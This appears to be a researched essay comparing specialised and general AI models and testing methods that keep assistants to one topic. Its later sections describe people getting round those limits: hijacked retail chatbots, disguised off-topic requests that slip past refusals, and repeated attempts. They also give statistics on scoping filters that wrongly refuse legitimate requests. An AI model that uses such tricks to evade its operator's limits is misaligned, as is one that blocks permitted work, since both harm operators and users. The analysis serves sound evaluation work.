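In November, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, compared eight general models with two medical systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. The Chinese medical model Baichuan-M4 came first, scoring 0.563 out of 1. The other medical system, OpenEvidence, scored 0.449, barely ahead of the general model Kimi-K3 at 0.446. Every system answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines correctly, so the differences came from applying the guidelines to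 patients. The test gave credit for naming the source of a rule, although the prompts didn't ask for it, which probably favours products designed to cite evidence. The researchers say their results don't resolve the dispute.

A column in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), mentions another favourable evaluation, from the Mayo Clinic, but that evaluation covered only five cases and the clinic is an investor in OpenEvidence. None of these studies measured whether patients got better.

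The dispute only partly bears on domain restriction, because better results from OpenEvidence would support narrow products but would not be evidence for narrow training. A reviewer of the NYU paper pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate's product are built on language models and cover all of medicine. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users. If they are right, a product can do better because it is designed for doctors, even if its underlying model was also trained on other subjects.

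### Fields in which specialised systems lead

Specialised systems have a much clearer lead in some work that isn't mainly reading and writing. AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a 2020 international protein-prediction contest. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement. Biologists now use its predictions routinely.

Google DeepMind trained GenCast (2024), a weather forecasting model, on about 40 years of weather records. It was more accurate than the European weather centre's leading physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast lead time. The centre put its own AI forecasting model into regular operation in February 2025.

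Chess allows a more direct comparison with general models. Stockfish, a free chess program, has an estimated rating above 3,500, while the highest human rating ever is 2,882. When eight language models played a tournament in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Newer models may well play better, but Stockfish examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer, and a language model would need far more computing power to do the same.

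The best evidence that specialised AI helps in practice comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each scan in the control group, as is usual. In the other group, a specialised AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' scan-reading workload by 44%.

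The trial compared AI-assisted radiologists with unassisted ones, so it doesn't show that a specialised system reads scans better than a general model would. The protein and weather results don't show an advantage over general models either, because they come from comparisons with other specialised methods. The results do show that a narrow system can be extremely useful, which the early safety writers' argument depended on, and that it can work without information about politics or persuasion.

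Each of these successful systems has a fixed kind of input and output. Its developers could measure success precisely and had either large archives of examples or, in chess, a game that a computer can play against itself. Some engineering tasks are similar. A program that predicts how a bridge deck moves in the wind resembles a weather model, and Drexler's 2015 design included such a simulator. But someone still has to find out what the town wants from its bridge, and that task looks much more like the ones general models do better.

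A general assistant can also use a specialist as a tool, by running Stockfish or AlphaFold and explaining the result. Customers would then still buy the assistant, even though the specialist is better at its task.

### Size, age, tools and budget

In most of the comparisons above, the models differed in at least one way besides specialisation, so the results don't isolate its effect. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models mostly did no better than several general ones, but warned against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in generation, scale of training and overall ability.

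Size tends to favour the general model, because a company that sells to everyone can afford to build a bigger one. The general model is also often newer, because a specialist company usually starts from an existing model and needs time to adapt and test it, and a better general model may appear in the meantime. One reviewer of the NYU study suggested that such tests partly measure how new a model is, and that specialists might regain the advantage if progress in general models slowed. The o1-ioi result supports the first suggestion, since the specialist model beat the general model of its time but lost to a later one.

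Tools can matter as much as training. In the science test, access to web search and a program for analysing images raised one general model's score from 36.6% to 45.5%, a gain larger than the gap between many of the models. OpenEvidence is built around searching the medical literature. Feng and colleagues let the general models search the web as well, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues didn't test general models with search, so a general model that lost to OpenEvidence in their comparison might have lost only because it couldn't search the literature.

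A limited budget often favours a specialist model, as the earlier cost figures suggested. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. The smallest MedGemma used 500 times less computation than the most compute-intensive model in the comparison. MedGemma gained its advantage while losing only a little of its general ability.

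Small specialist models are most clearly useful for office tasks such as sorting patients' requests. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with only 100 million parameters did this better than a general-purpose model and a medical model with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers acknowledge that the small model had an unfair advantage, because they had trained it on the hospital's own data and given the larger models no examples. Still, a hospital that has such data would be sensible to train a small model on it.

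A fair test of specialisation would hold all four factors constant. Researchers can do this fairly well with small open models, as Keng and Sun did for one pair, but nobody outside the leading companies can do it with the largest models. The available comparisons are therefore more useful for deciding what to buy this year than for estimating what narrow training could achieve with equal resources.

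### What correlated scores imply

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed the scores of dozens of openly available models on a range of standard tests in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a single weighted combination of the scores captured about 80% of the variation. A model's position on this one scale was therefore a good guide to its scores in subjects as different as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a similar common factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

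General models keep overtaking specialists partly because a model's abilities tend to improve together. If a developer's next model is more capable overall, it will probably be better at medicine, law and programming, even if nobody worked on medicine in particular. To stay ahead in medicine, a specialist built on the previous model has to gain more from its extra training than the new model gains from its general improvements.

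It is less clear that the common factor is an ability, meaning a single mechanism inside the model that raises scores in every subject. Models trained with more computing power are usually also trained on more data in every subject, and that alone would make their scores rise together. The correlation therefore doesn't show that learning one subject improves another. Testing that requires controlled training experiments, which have found that the effect depends on the subjects.

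The correlation also weakens among models of similar overall strength. In the Chinese medical test, the rankings on two kinds of open-ended case had a correlation of only 0.19, though the test covered just ten systems, so the true figure could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive. OpenEvidence came seventh on the short cases, which stated the clinical question, and first on the laboratory reports, where the system had to find the problem itself. A hospital choosing between two leading products can't rely on their general scores and needs to test them on its own work.

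Finally, these studies include only models that can take a broad range of written tests, so they leave out specialist systems such as Stockfish and GenCast. The correlations describe what tends to happen when developers train language models on many subjects. They can't show that a system must be good at everything to be very good at one thing. Stockfish is a counterexample, since it beats every human player at chess and can do nothing else.

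## What companies built and what people used it for

Test scores help customers choose between existing products, but at least two companies aimed for general AI before they had anything to sell. In its early years, OpenAI was a non-profit with 60 researchers and engineers, and its stated mission was to build safe AGI. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No single narrow system could meet that definition, though a large collection of specialist systems might, as Drexler argued a year later.

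The charter does not discuss products or customers, though OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources". In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that this was to raise more capital for building safe AGI. Companies' accounts of their own motives deserve some suspicion, since an ambitious mission also attracts staff and investors. But OpenAI published its charter two years before it released its first commercial product, so demand for chatbots can't have been its original reason for trying to build AGI.

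DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, summed up its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. But it also built AlphaFold and GenCast, two of the most successful narrow systems so far. A company aiming at general intelligence can evidently still build a narrow system when that is the best way to solve a problem.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

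OpenAI's first commercial product, released in June 2020, was an interface that let other companies' software send text to GPT-3 and get text back. OpenAI (2020) contrasted it with most AI systems, which have a single use, and invited customers to try it on "virtually any English language task". Customers could adapt the model to a task by showing it a few examples or paying for further training on a larger set.

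OpenAI said it was selling access to GPT-3 to pay for its research and to learn what goes wrong when people use powerful AI in the real world. It kept the model on its own computers partly so it could cut off customers who misused it. These reasons would have applied equally to a narrow product. GPT-3 was general because OpenAI had pretrained it on broad text, and a general interface was probably the simplest way to sell it.

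OpenAI's rules at the time favoured narrow applications. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and the reviewers asked how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered applications that let people freely generate large amounts of text "especially susceptible to misuse". Its possible safeguards included human review, limits on the length of inputs and outputs, and "topicality limitations", which would keep an application to certain topics. In effect, OpenAI had an allow-list of customers and uses for a model that could do much more. Even so, by September the company had received tens of thousands of requests for access, as OpenAI (2020) reported when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

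On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was about as open-ended as an application can be. OpenAI called it a "research preview", made it free, and said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people had registered by 5 December. Weekly users passed 100 million after a year and 700 million by the end of July 2025.

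The modest label suggests that OpenAI didn't expect this. ChatGPT's popularity is good evidence that people wanted something it offered, but it was free and easy to use as well as broad. The behaviour of people who stayed is better evidence about breadth. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that every group sent more messages as time went on. They attribute this to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses, and a product that handles only one subject gives its users fewer new uses to discover.

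### What people asked ChatGPT to do

Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. An AI model sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no researcher had to read them. The sample covers logged-in adults on free and paid consumer plans. It excludes business and university accounts, as well as deleted conversations, which may well be more personal than average. Six of the seven researchers had a position at OpenAI, and outsiders can't check the private data, but the researchers did compare the AI's sorting with human judgments on a public set of conversations.

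The table gives the largest of the seven broad topics into which they grouped the categories.

| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and fitness plans | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 2% | 7% |
| Technical help, such as programming and mathematics | 12% | 5% |

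Over the whole period, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, mathematical calculation for 3%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. A version of ChatGPT limited to programming would not have helped with about 96% of messages. A version limited to practical guidance, the largest topic, would have left out about 71%, and that topic is too varied to count as a single domain because it includes both algebra lessons and workout plans. Tutoring alone made up 10.2% of messages, but tutoring in any school subject requires very broad knowledge.

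Most of these categories describe a kind of help rather than a subject. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, which could have been a personal letter or a bridge inspection report. The study therefore can't show how many messages concerned engineering or law. It does show that no single narrow product could have replaced ChatGPT, though a large enough collection of them might have covered most of the same requests.

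Use also moved away from the technical work that the early safety writers had in mind. Messages related to paid work more than tripled in a year, to about 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, so the work-related share fell from 47% to 27%.

### What people asked Claude to do

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. For the latest report, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) used an AI model to sort conversations by their main output. The conversations came from Claude's chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and personal or practical guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

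The June report also tracks use by hour and day. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and questions about sleep peaked around 5 a.m. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Many people need help with a given subject only occasionally, and someone who thinks about tax for one week a year has little reason to find, learn and pay for a separate tax assistant.

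Claude's users do far more programming than ChatGPT's. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from a week in February. Coding was still the largest use, at 35%, according to The Decoder, while the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% of use to 19% in three months. Chatterji and colleagues think the gap partly reflects different kinds of customers. Neither company's figures therefore measure what people in general want from AI. The figures also suggest that a coding product, which both companies sell, could do very well serving only programmers.

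### Whether the same person wants many kinds of help

These studies mostly count messages or conversations, and those totals don't show whether individuals used ChatGPT for many purposes. If a million people each used it for one purpose, and the purposes differed, the totals would look just as varied. Separate narrow products might then have suited those people equally well. Surveys that ask individuals about several uses can help show how varied each person's use is.

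The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey comprised 15,925 interviews between May and August, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The first two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents had used AI for both information and advice, though some may have used different products for each. In 14 of the countries, Gallup did not select participants at random, so the percentages may not hold for young people as a whole.

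A third of young people can use AI as a companion while only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection, because the survey counted people and the ChatGPT study counted messages. Someone who confides in a chatbot once a month and asks it for homework help every day would fit both results. The ChatGPT study also left out users under 18 and other companies' products.

An American survey gives more direct evidence that people bring many subjects to one assistant. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of online US adults had social interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Of this group, 67% had also consulted their chatbot about health and lifestyle, 41% about money, 39% about careers or education, 31% about family issues and 30% about legal matters. These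 shares add up to 208%, so on average they had asked about roughly two of the five subjects. People who talk to a chatbot socially are probably heavier users than most, so ordinary customers may ask about fewer.

Adults in general seem to use AI less intensively. *How US adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* (WTOP News, 2025) reports that 60% of Americans said they used AI to find information at least sometimes, about 40% for work tasks and about a quarter for shopping. The poll is well over a year old, but neither organisation behind it sells AI.

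Many young Americans use ChatGPT for help with their mental health, even though dedicated chatbots exist. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans aged 18 to 24 have used a chatbot for this purpose, and that ChatGPT was by far the most popular. Their most common reason for using a chatbot was that it is always available, and the next was that they felt less judged than when talking to people. A dedicated chatbot would share both advantages. Many of these young people probably chose ChatGPT because they were already using it for other things.

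### Narrow products that run on general models

Companies have sold narrow products based on general models since OpenAI's first interface. According to VentureBeat, its pilot customers in 2020 included Casetext (legal research software), Quizlet (study tools), Replika (a companion chatbot) and Koko (mental health support). Each company's customers saw a product for one purpose, but the same general model could serve all four.

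The arrangement has since spread to much of the market. OpenEvidence and UpToDate's assistant, the clinical products discussed earlier, are also built on language models. For programmers, OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, both of which can work through long tasks on their own. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the share of technical requests in ChatGPT fell partly because programmers had moved to such tools. Some customers with a lot of work in one field do, then, leave a general assistant for a specialised product. The software is designed for their work, but the model inside it can usually still discuss medicine or write a poem.

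Some customers also use that spare ability. In its June report, Anthropic found that people produce blog posts with Claude Code as well as with the chat product. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that led to a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, whereas the median Claude Code session took one instruction. Claude Code also worked more autonomously when researchers compared sessions using models from the same Sonnet line, so the difference came at least partly from the product. A firm can therefore change how people work by redesigning the software around a general model, which costs far less than pretraining a specialist.

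A similar mismatch between jobs and uses appeared in Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other tasks. A product designed around the job title "manager" might have missed most of what these managers wanted. The survey excluded infrequent users, and only 12% of respondents were women, so it describes committed customers and not the general public.

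### Specialised and restricted models in 2026

The large AI companies mostly left specialised products to their customers until April 2026, when OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* calls it the company's first domain-specific model series. Anthropic has a comparable product, Claude for Life Sciences, according to Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

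OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives separate reasons for specialising the model and for restricting access to it. OpenAI specialised the model to be better at combining published papers, specialised databases and experimental results, as biologists have to do. It restricted access because the same skills could help someone misuse biology. At first only approved organisations in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply.

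The specialised model's lead over OpenAI's general ones is modest. The first version beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of biological research skills. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a later version that combines GPT-5.5's programming and tool skills with greater strength in chemistry and genomics. This version scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% in genomics and 63.2% on help with laboratory work, compared with 25.1%, 20.4% and 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI designed all three tests. The later version also used fewer tokens, including 31% fewer in the genomics test, which could matter more to a large customer than a point or two of accuracy.

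OpenAI could have afforded to pretrain GPT-Rosalind on biology alone, but it evidently preferred to keep the skills of its general models. Biologists need programming to analyse genetic data and ordinary language to read papers. GPT-Rosalind is a specialist in that it is stronger in biology, but there is no sign that it is weaker in other fields.

OpenAI's cybersecurity models depart even further from the early safety proposals. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 "trained to be cyber-permissive", which means it will help with security work that the ordinary model might decline. In an explanation quoted by 9to5Mac, OpenAI said it gave access first to vetted companies and researchers because the model was more permissive. For its next model, OpenAI set up three levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 has the standard safeguards,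 verified defenders get more finely adjusted ones, and GPT-5.5-Cyber has the fewest restrictions and the strictest checks on who is using it.

The "specialised" version of GPT-5.5 has fewer restrictions than the general version. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI has moved from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets access. Limiting who can use a model is different from limiting its domain, because an approved user may still be able to ask about anything.

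Anthropic restricted a general model for similar reasons. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, so they could find and fix security flaws. Anthropic called the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability", since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find its weaknesses. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that the company thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and some biological questions. A small group of approved users got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

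Anthropic's explanation resembles Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could train a system to drive red cars well and leave it unable to drive blue ones. If Anthropic is right, a company that wants to sell a very good programming assistant can't avoid making it very good at hacking too, and can only control who uses that skill and when. However, this is only Anthropic's account of its own model.

### How to tell the explanations apart

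Usage figures can't show why general-purpose assistants prevailed over restricted ones, because people can only use what companies offer. In 2022 nobody offered the public a free chatbot that was as capable as ChatGPT but limited to one subject. The figures show that people used general-purpose assistants for many purposes once they had them, but not whether they would have been satisfied with narrower ones.

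The possible causes also reinforced one another. OpenAI's mission led it to develop general models, and income from those models helped pay for the next ones. In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the interface had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". Either mission or demand could explain a rise in investment after a popular release.

Companies that never set out to build AGI can help isolate the effect of that mission. Casetext wanted to sell legal research, and its customers presumably didn't care whether the software could do anything else. It still tried a general model. Renting a model that someone else has already pretrained is cheap, which is enough to explain the choice without a mission or customer demand for breadth. But Casetext could choose only from existing models, and the one it tried was made by a company with a mission to build AGI. To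 find out what firms like Casetext would have done otherwise, researchers would need a case in which a legal model of similar quality was available at a similar price.

Demand would be easier to test. A company could take people who sign up for help with one subject, such as law, and randomly give some of them the full assistant and others a version of the same assistant limited to that subject. If the second group left much sooner, or stayed only at a large discount, breadth would be worth a lot to customers. If most of them hardly noticed the limit, the company could sell a narrow product without losing much. The test would have to run for months, since people discover new uses slowly, and the limited version would have to decline questions about other subjects.

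## Tests of assistants told or trained to stay on one subject

Many companies want an assistant that declines questions outside its subject, and several have had trouble getting one. In late 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a sales chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. A software engineer shopping for a car noticed this and asked it for a Python script, which it wrote, according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*. Other people posted chats in which it wrote code for fluid-flow equations or appeared to recommend a Ford, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealers AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords Gave Free Access to ChatGPT*.

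Larger companies have had the same problem. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) confirmed that Amazon's chatbot would write a short program or give a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes Amazon's assistant refusing to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listing places to get dangerous chemicals. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that Sierra, a chatbot supplier, apologised to Gap after someone got the clothing retailer's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany.

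Some widely shared examples may be fake. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence that McDonald's chatbot ever debugged code. Chipotle told CIO that a similar post about its own chatbot, Pepper, was Photoshopped and that Pepper couldn't write code. But *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) reports that developers did get code from Pepper, that one of them connected it to a programming tool, and that Chipotle then changed its software to stop this. The original post could still have been fake, but Wright's account contradicts Chipotle's claim that Pepper couldn't write code.

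Off-topic requests can be expensive for a company that pays by the token. Nik Kale, a security specialist, told CIO that an ordinary customer question takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a programming question can easily take more than 2,000. If off-topic chats cost ten times as much as normal ones and made up 5% of traffic, they would account for about a third of the bill. An analyst at the research firm Gartner was less worried, because most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models.

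### How the methods work

Scoping means making a general model answer requests in one domain and refuse the rest. The easiest method is a system prompt that names the permitted subject and tells the model to decline everything else. This relies entirely on the model's tendency to follow instructions, and a user's message can lead the model off that subject. Kale called such a prompt "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism."

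A developer can also fine-tune the model on refusals. The training examples pair permitted requests with good answers and off-topic requests with a fixed sentence such as "I cannot answer that." The developer hopes the model will also refuse off-topic requests that weren't among the examples.

Another method leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier that reads the model's internal state. As the model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The classifier, a much smaller network, learns from averages of these numbers to tell permitted requests from off-topic ones. If it classes a request as off-topic, the surrounding software can return a refusal instead of the model's answer.

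Circuit breakers, which other researchers had developed to stop dangerous answers, change the internal numbers themselves. Let *r(x)* be the original model's representation of a request *x*, meaning the numbers at certain chosen layers, and let *r′(x)* be the representation after training. The training tries to make two quantities small:

- for permitted requests, the squared distance between *r(x)* and *r′(x)*
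- for off-topic requests, max(0, cos(*r(x)*, *r′(x)*))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore keeps the lists for permitted requests close to where they were and turns the lists for off-topic requests away from their original direction. The model can then no longer process an off-topic request normally and often repeats the same word, which a customer might find stranger than a polite refusal.

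### The IBM comparison

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), from IBM Research, appears to be the first systematic test of these methods. In one experiment, the researchers allowed Mistral-7B, a small open model, to do six kinds of text classification and generation tasks, such as summarising news and judging whether a film review was positive. All the refusal examples came from mathematics and programming. The researchers then tested the model on unfamiliar off-topic requests, including biology questions and general requests such as a recipe for lunch.

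| Method | Permitted requests refused | Maths and programming requests refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Classifier | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The other methods all used the system prompt too, so fine-tuning made the model less likely to refuse unfamiliar requests. A plausible explanation is that the refusal examples taught the model to refuse mathematics and programming and answer everything else, even though the system prompt listed what it was allowed to answer.

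More varied refusal examples largely fixed this. When the researchers drew them from several kinds of task, fine-tuning gave the best results overall. It also made the model better at its permitted work, since half the training consisted of good answers to permitted requests. But a developer can't collect examples of every subject a customer might raise, and narrow fine-tuning can have side effects on other subjects, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

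The classifier refused more of the unfamiliar requests than the other methods did, but it also turned away nearly a fifth of the permitted ones. Suppose a shop's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, 50 of them off-topic. At the rates in the table, the classifier would stop about 45 of the 50 and turn away about 180 genuine customers. The system prompt alone would stop 21 and turn away 95. Most shops would probably rather pay to answer some off-topic requests, such as those for Python code, than turn away so many customers.

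These rates depend heavily on the task. In one test, Yunis and colleagues permitted only mathematics and programming and took their refusal examples from the six kinds of text work. The classifier refused 93% of unfamiliar requests and only 4% of permitted ones. Circuit breakers refused 96% of unfamiliar requests but also 16% of permitted ones, the same share as the system prompt alone. Circuit-breaker training is designed to preserve how the model responds to permitted requests, so it also preserves mistaken refusals.

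The percentages are also approximate, because the researchers detected most refusals by searching the start of each answer for words such as "cannot". Some of the general requests may have asked for a summary or a story, which the model was supposed to provide, so the right refusal rate might have been below 100%.

Yunis and colleagues also tried much narrower limits, such as allowing summaries of news but no other summaries. This worked well with most methods if the refusal examples included the neighbouring tasks. For the bridge assistant, that would mean training it to refuse questions about tunnels and cranes as well as requests for poetry. Most methods needed as few as 128 examples, so a small firm could do this. Circuit breakers were much harder to set up, because small changes in the length of training could make the results vary widely.

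Finally, the researchers tested the methods on requests designed to get around the limit. Circuit breakers and the classifier held up better than the system prompt or fine-tuning, but none came close to perfect. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations mainly near the end of a request, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. The researchers think fine-tuning therefore leaves gaps that a user can exploit.

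### Gatekeepers and mistaken refusals

Developers can avoid collecting refusal examples by training a classifier on permitted requests alone and having it flag anything unusual. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, did this with two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They translated each layer's activity into a list of recognisable features and recorded which features usually followed which from one layer to the next. They treated a request as off-topic if it produced an unfamiliar sequence.

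A simple version of the method rated a randomly chosen off-topic text as more unusual than a randomly chosen permitted one about 92% of the time. The figure was 84% when the researchers looked at each layer separately. The method worked well for broad subjects but, at least in the smaller model, much less well for 150 very specific kinds of request. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate so many similar requests.

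A company can also have a separate language model check each request before it reaches the main assistant. How well this works depends heavily on the model chosen. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) reports that two small models, Mistral 7B and Granite 4 Tiny, were good at stopping off-topic requests but would have blocked most valid ones under standard prompting. It also warns that an operator could use such a filter for censorship by quietly narrowing the list of permitted subjects.

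*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant that answers questions about academic policy and checks for problems before, during and after it writes an answer. Strict checks often blocked valid questions that contained a forbidden term, so the developers had the software search the university's policies for related material and offer the student a rephrased question to click on. This makes a mistaken refusal easier for the student to recover from, though it doesn't make the checks more accurate.

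### OffTopicEval

*OffTopicEval*, the source of the earlier nutrition example, also calls itself the first systematic evaluation of its kind, although the IBM study appeared the year before. It tested 20 open models with its own system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. The prompts were more careful than many real ones because they listed permitted and forbidden behaviour, gave examples of both, and supplied a standard refusal.

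Each assistant got 50 permitted questions in each of three languages. For the off-topic questions, the researchers took 3,351 factual questions from a collection of exam questions and asked each one both plainly and disguised as a question about the assistant's subject.

The score combines the percentage of permitted requests that a model accepts, *A*, with the average percentage of plain and disguised off-topic requests that it refuses, *R*:

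Score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0.

In English, the largest Qwen-3 model, with 235 billion parameters, accepted 99.05% of permitted requests. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic requests but only 28.70% of disguised ones, so *R* is 64.01. Its score is therefore 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77. The table compares it with other models, including three available only through their companies' own services.

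| Model | Permitted requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |

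Mistral 24B scores slightly higher than Qwen-3 235B on the benchmark because it refuses far more disguised requests, but it also refuses more than a quarter of permitted questions. Without the disguised requests, Qwen would score about 99 and Mistral about 84, so a company whose customers rarely try to trick its chatbot should prefer Qwen.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures. But the researchers also tried another disguise for a programming request, which they did not publish, and it worked on ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a slightly earlier model than Opus 4.1. They therefore consider a high score necessary but not sufficient.

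Five of the seven Qwen models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning were worse at staying on topic in English when they reasoned before answering, perhaps because reasoning can lead a model to accept a disguised request. But reasoning raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 65.10 to 88.64.

Answering one off-topic request can also make an assistant more likely to answer others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 68.92% of disguised off-topic requests and 99.60% of plain ones. After it had answered one disguised request, it refused only 2.79% of later disguised requests and 52.99% of plain ones in the same conversation. An operator could limit this by ending or resetting a conversation after a lapse, but would need a way to detect the lapse.

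When the researchers added a reminder after each user message to focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 70B's score rose from 53.92 to 94.99. The same reminder reduced the share of permitted requests that Gemma-3 27B accepted from 73.71% to 37.14%. It helped Mistral 24B in English but caused it to reject most permitted requests in Chinese and Hindi. An operator would need to test a reminder on each model and in each language its customers use.

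Newer models may respond differently, since all of these date from 2025 or earlier. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests a related skill in eight models acting as security-testing agents, each given a goal and an explicit limit on what it may do to reach it. Violation rates differed by more than 50 percentage points between models, but by only 0.4 points between limits stated in a casual message and those stated in a formal brief. An operator would apparently gain more from choosing a different model than from rewriting a clear instruction in more formal language.

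### When a limit on answers is enough

All these methods limit what the model does without removing its abilities. Even for fine-tuning and circuit breakers, Yunis and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. Anyone with the files could delete the added parameters and get the general model back.

A limit that sometimes fails is good enough for most shops and service desks. If a bank's chatbot occasionally writes a recipe, it costs the bank a few cents and perhaps some embarrassment. An adviser at Info-Tech Research Group pointed out to CIO that people who want free programming help can usually get it more easily elsewhere. Scoping is also useful inside a company, where it can send an engineer's question to the right assistant and employees have little reason to disguise their requests. In such cases, the operator can accept some off-topic answers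 in return for fewer mistaken refusals.

The same methods are much weaker protection when a single answer could do serious harm. If a model refuses 95% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, but people can learn from their failures and share what works. An operator can reduce the risk by checking who its users are and suspending those who keep trying, though neither measure helps once someone has a copy of the model.

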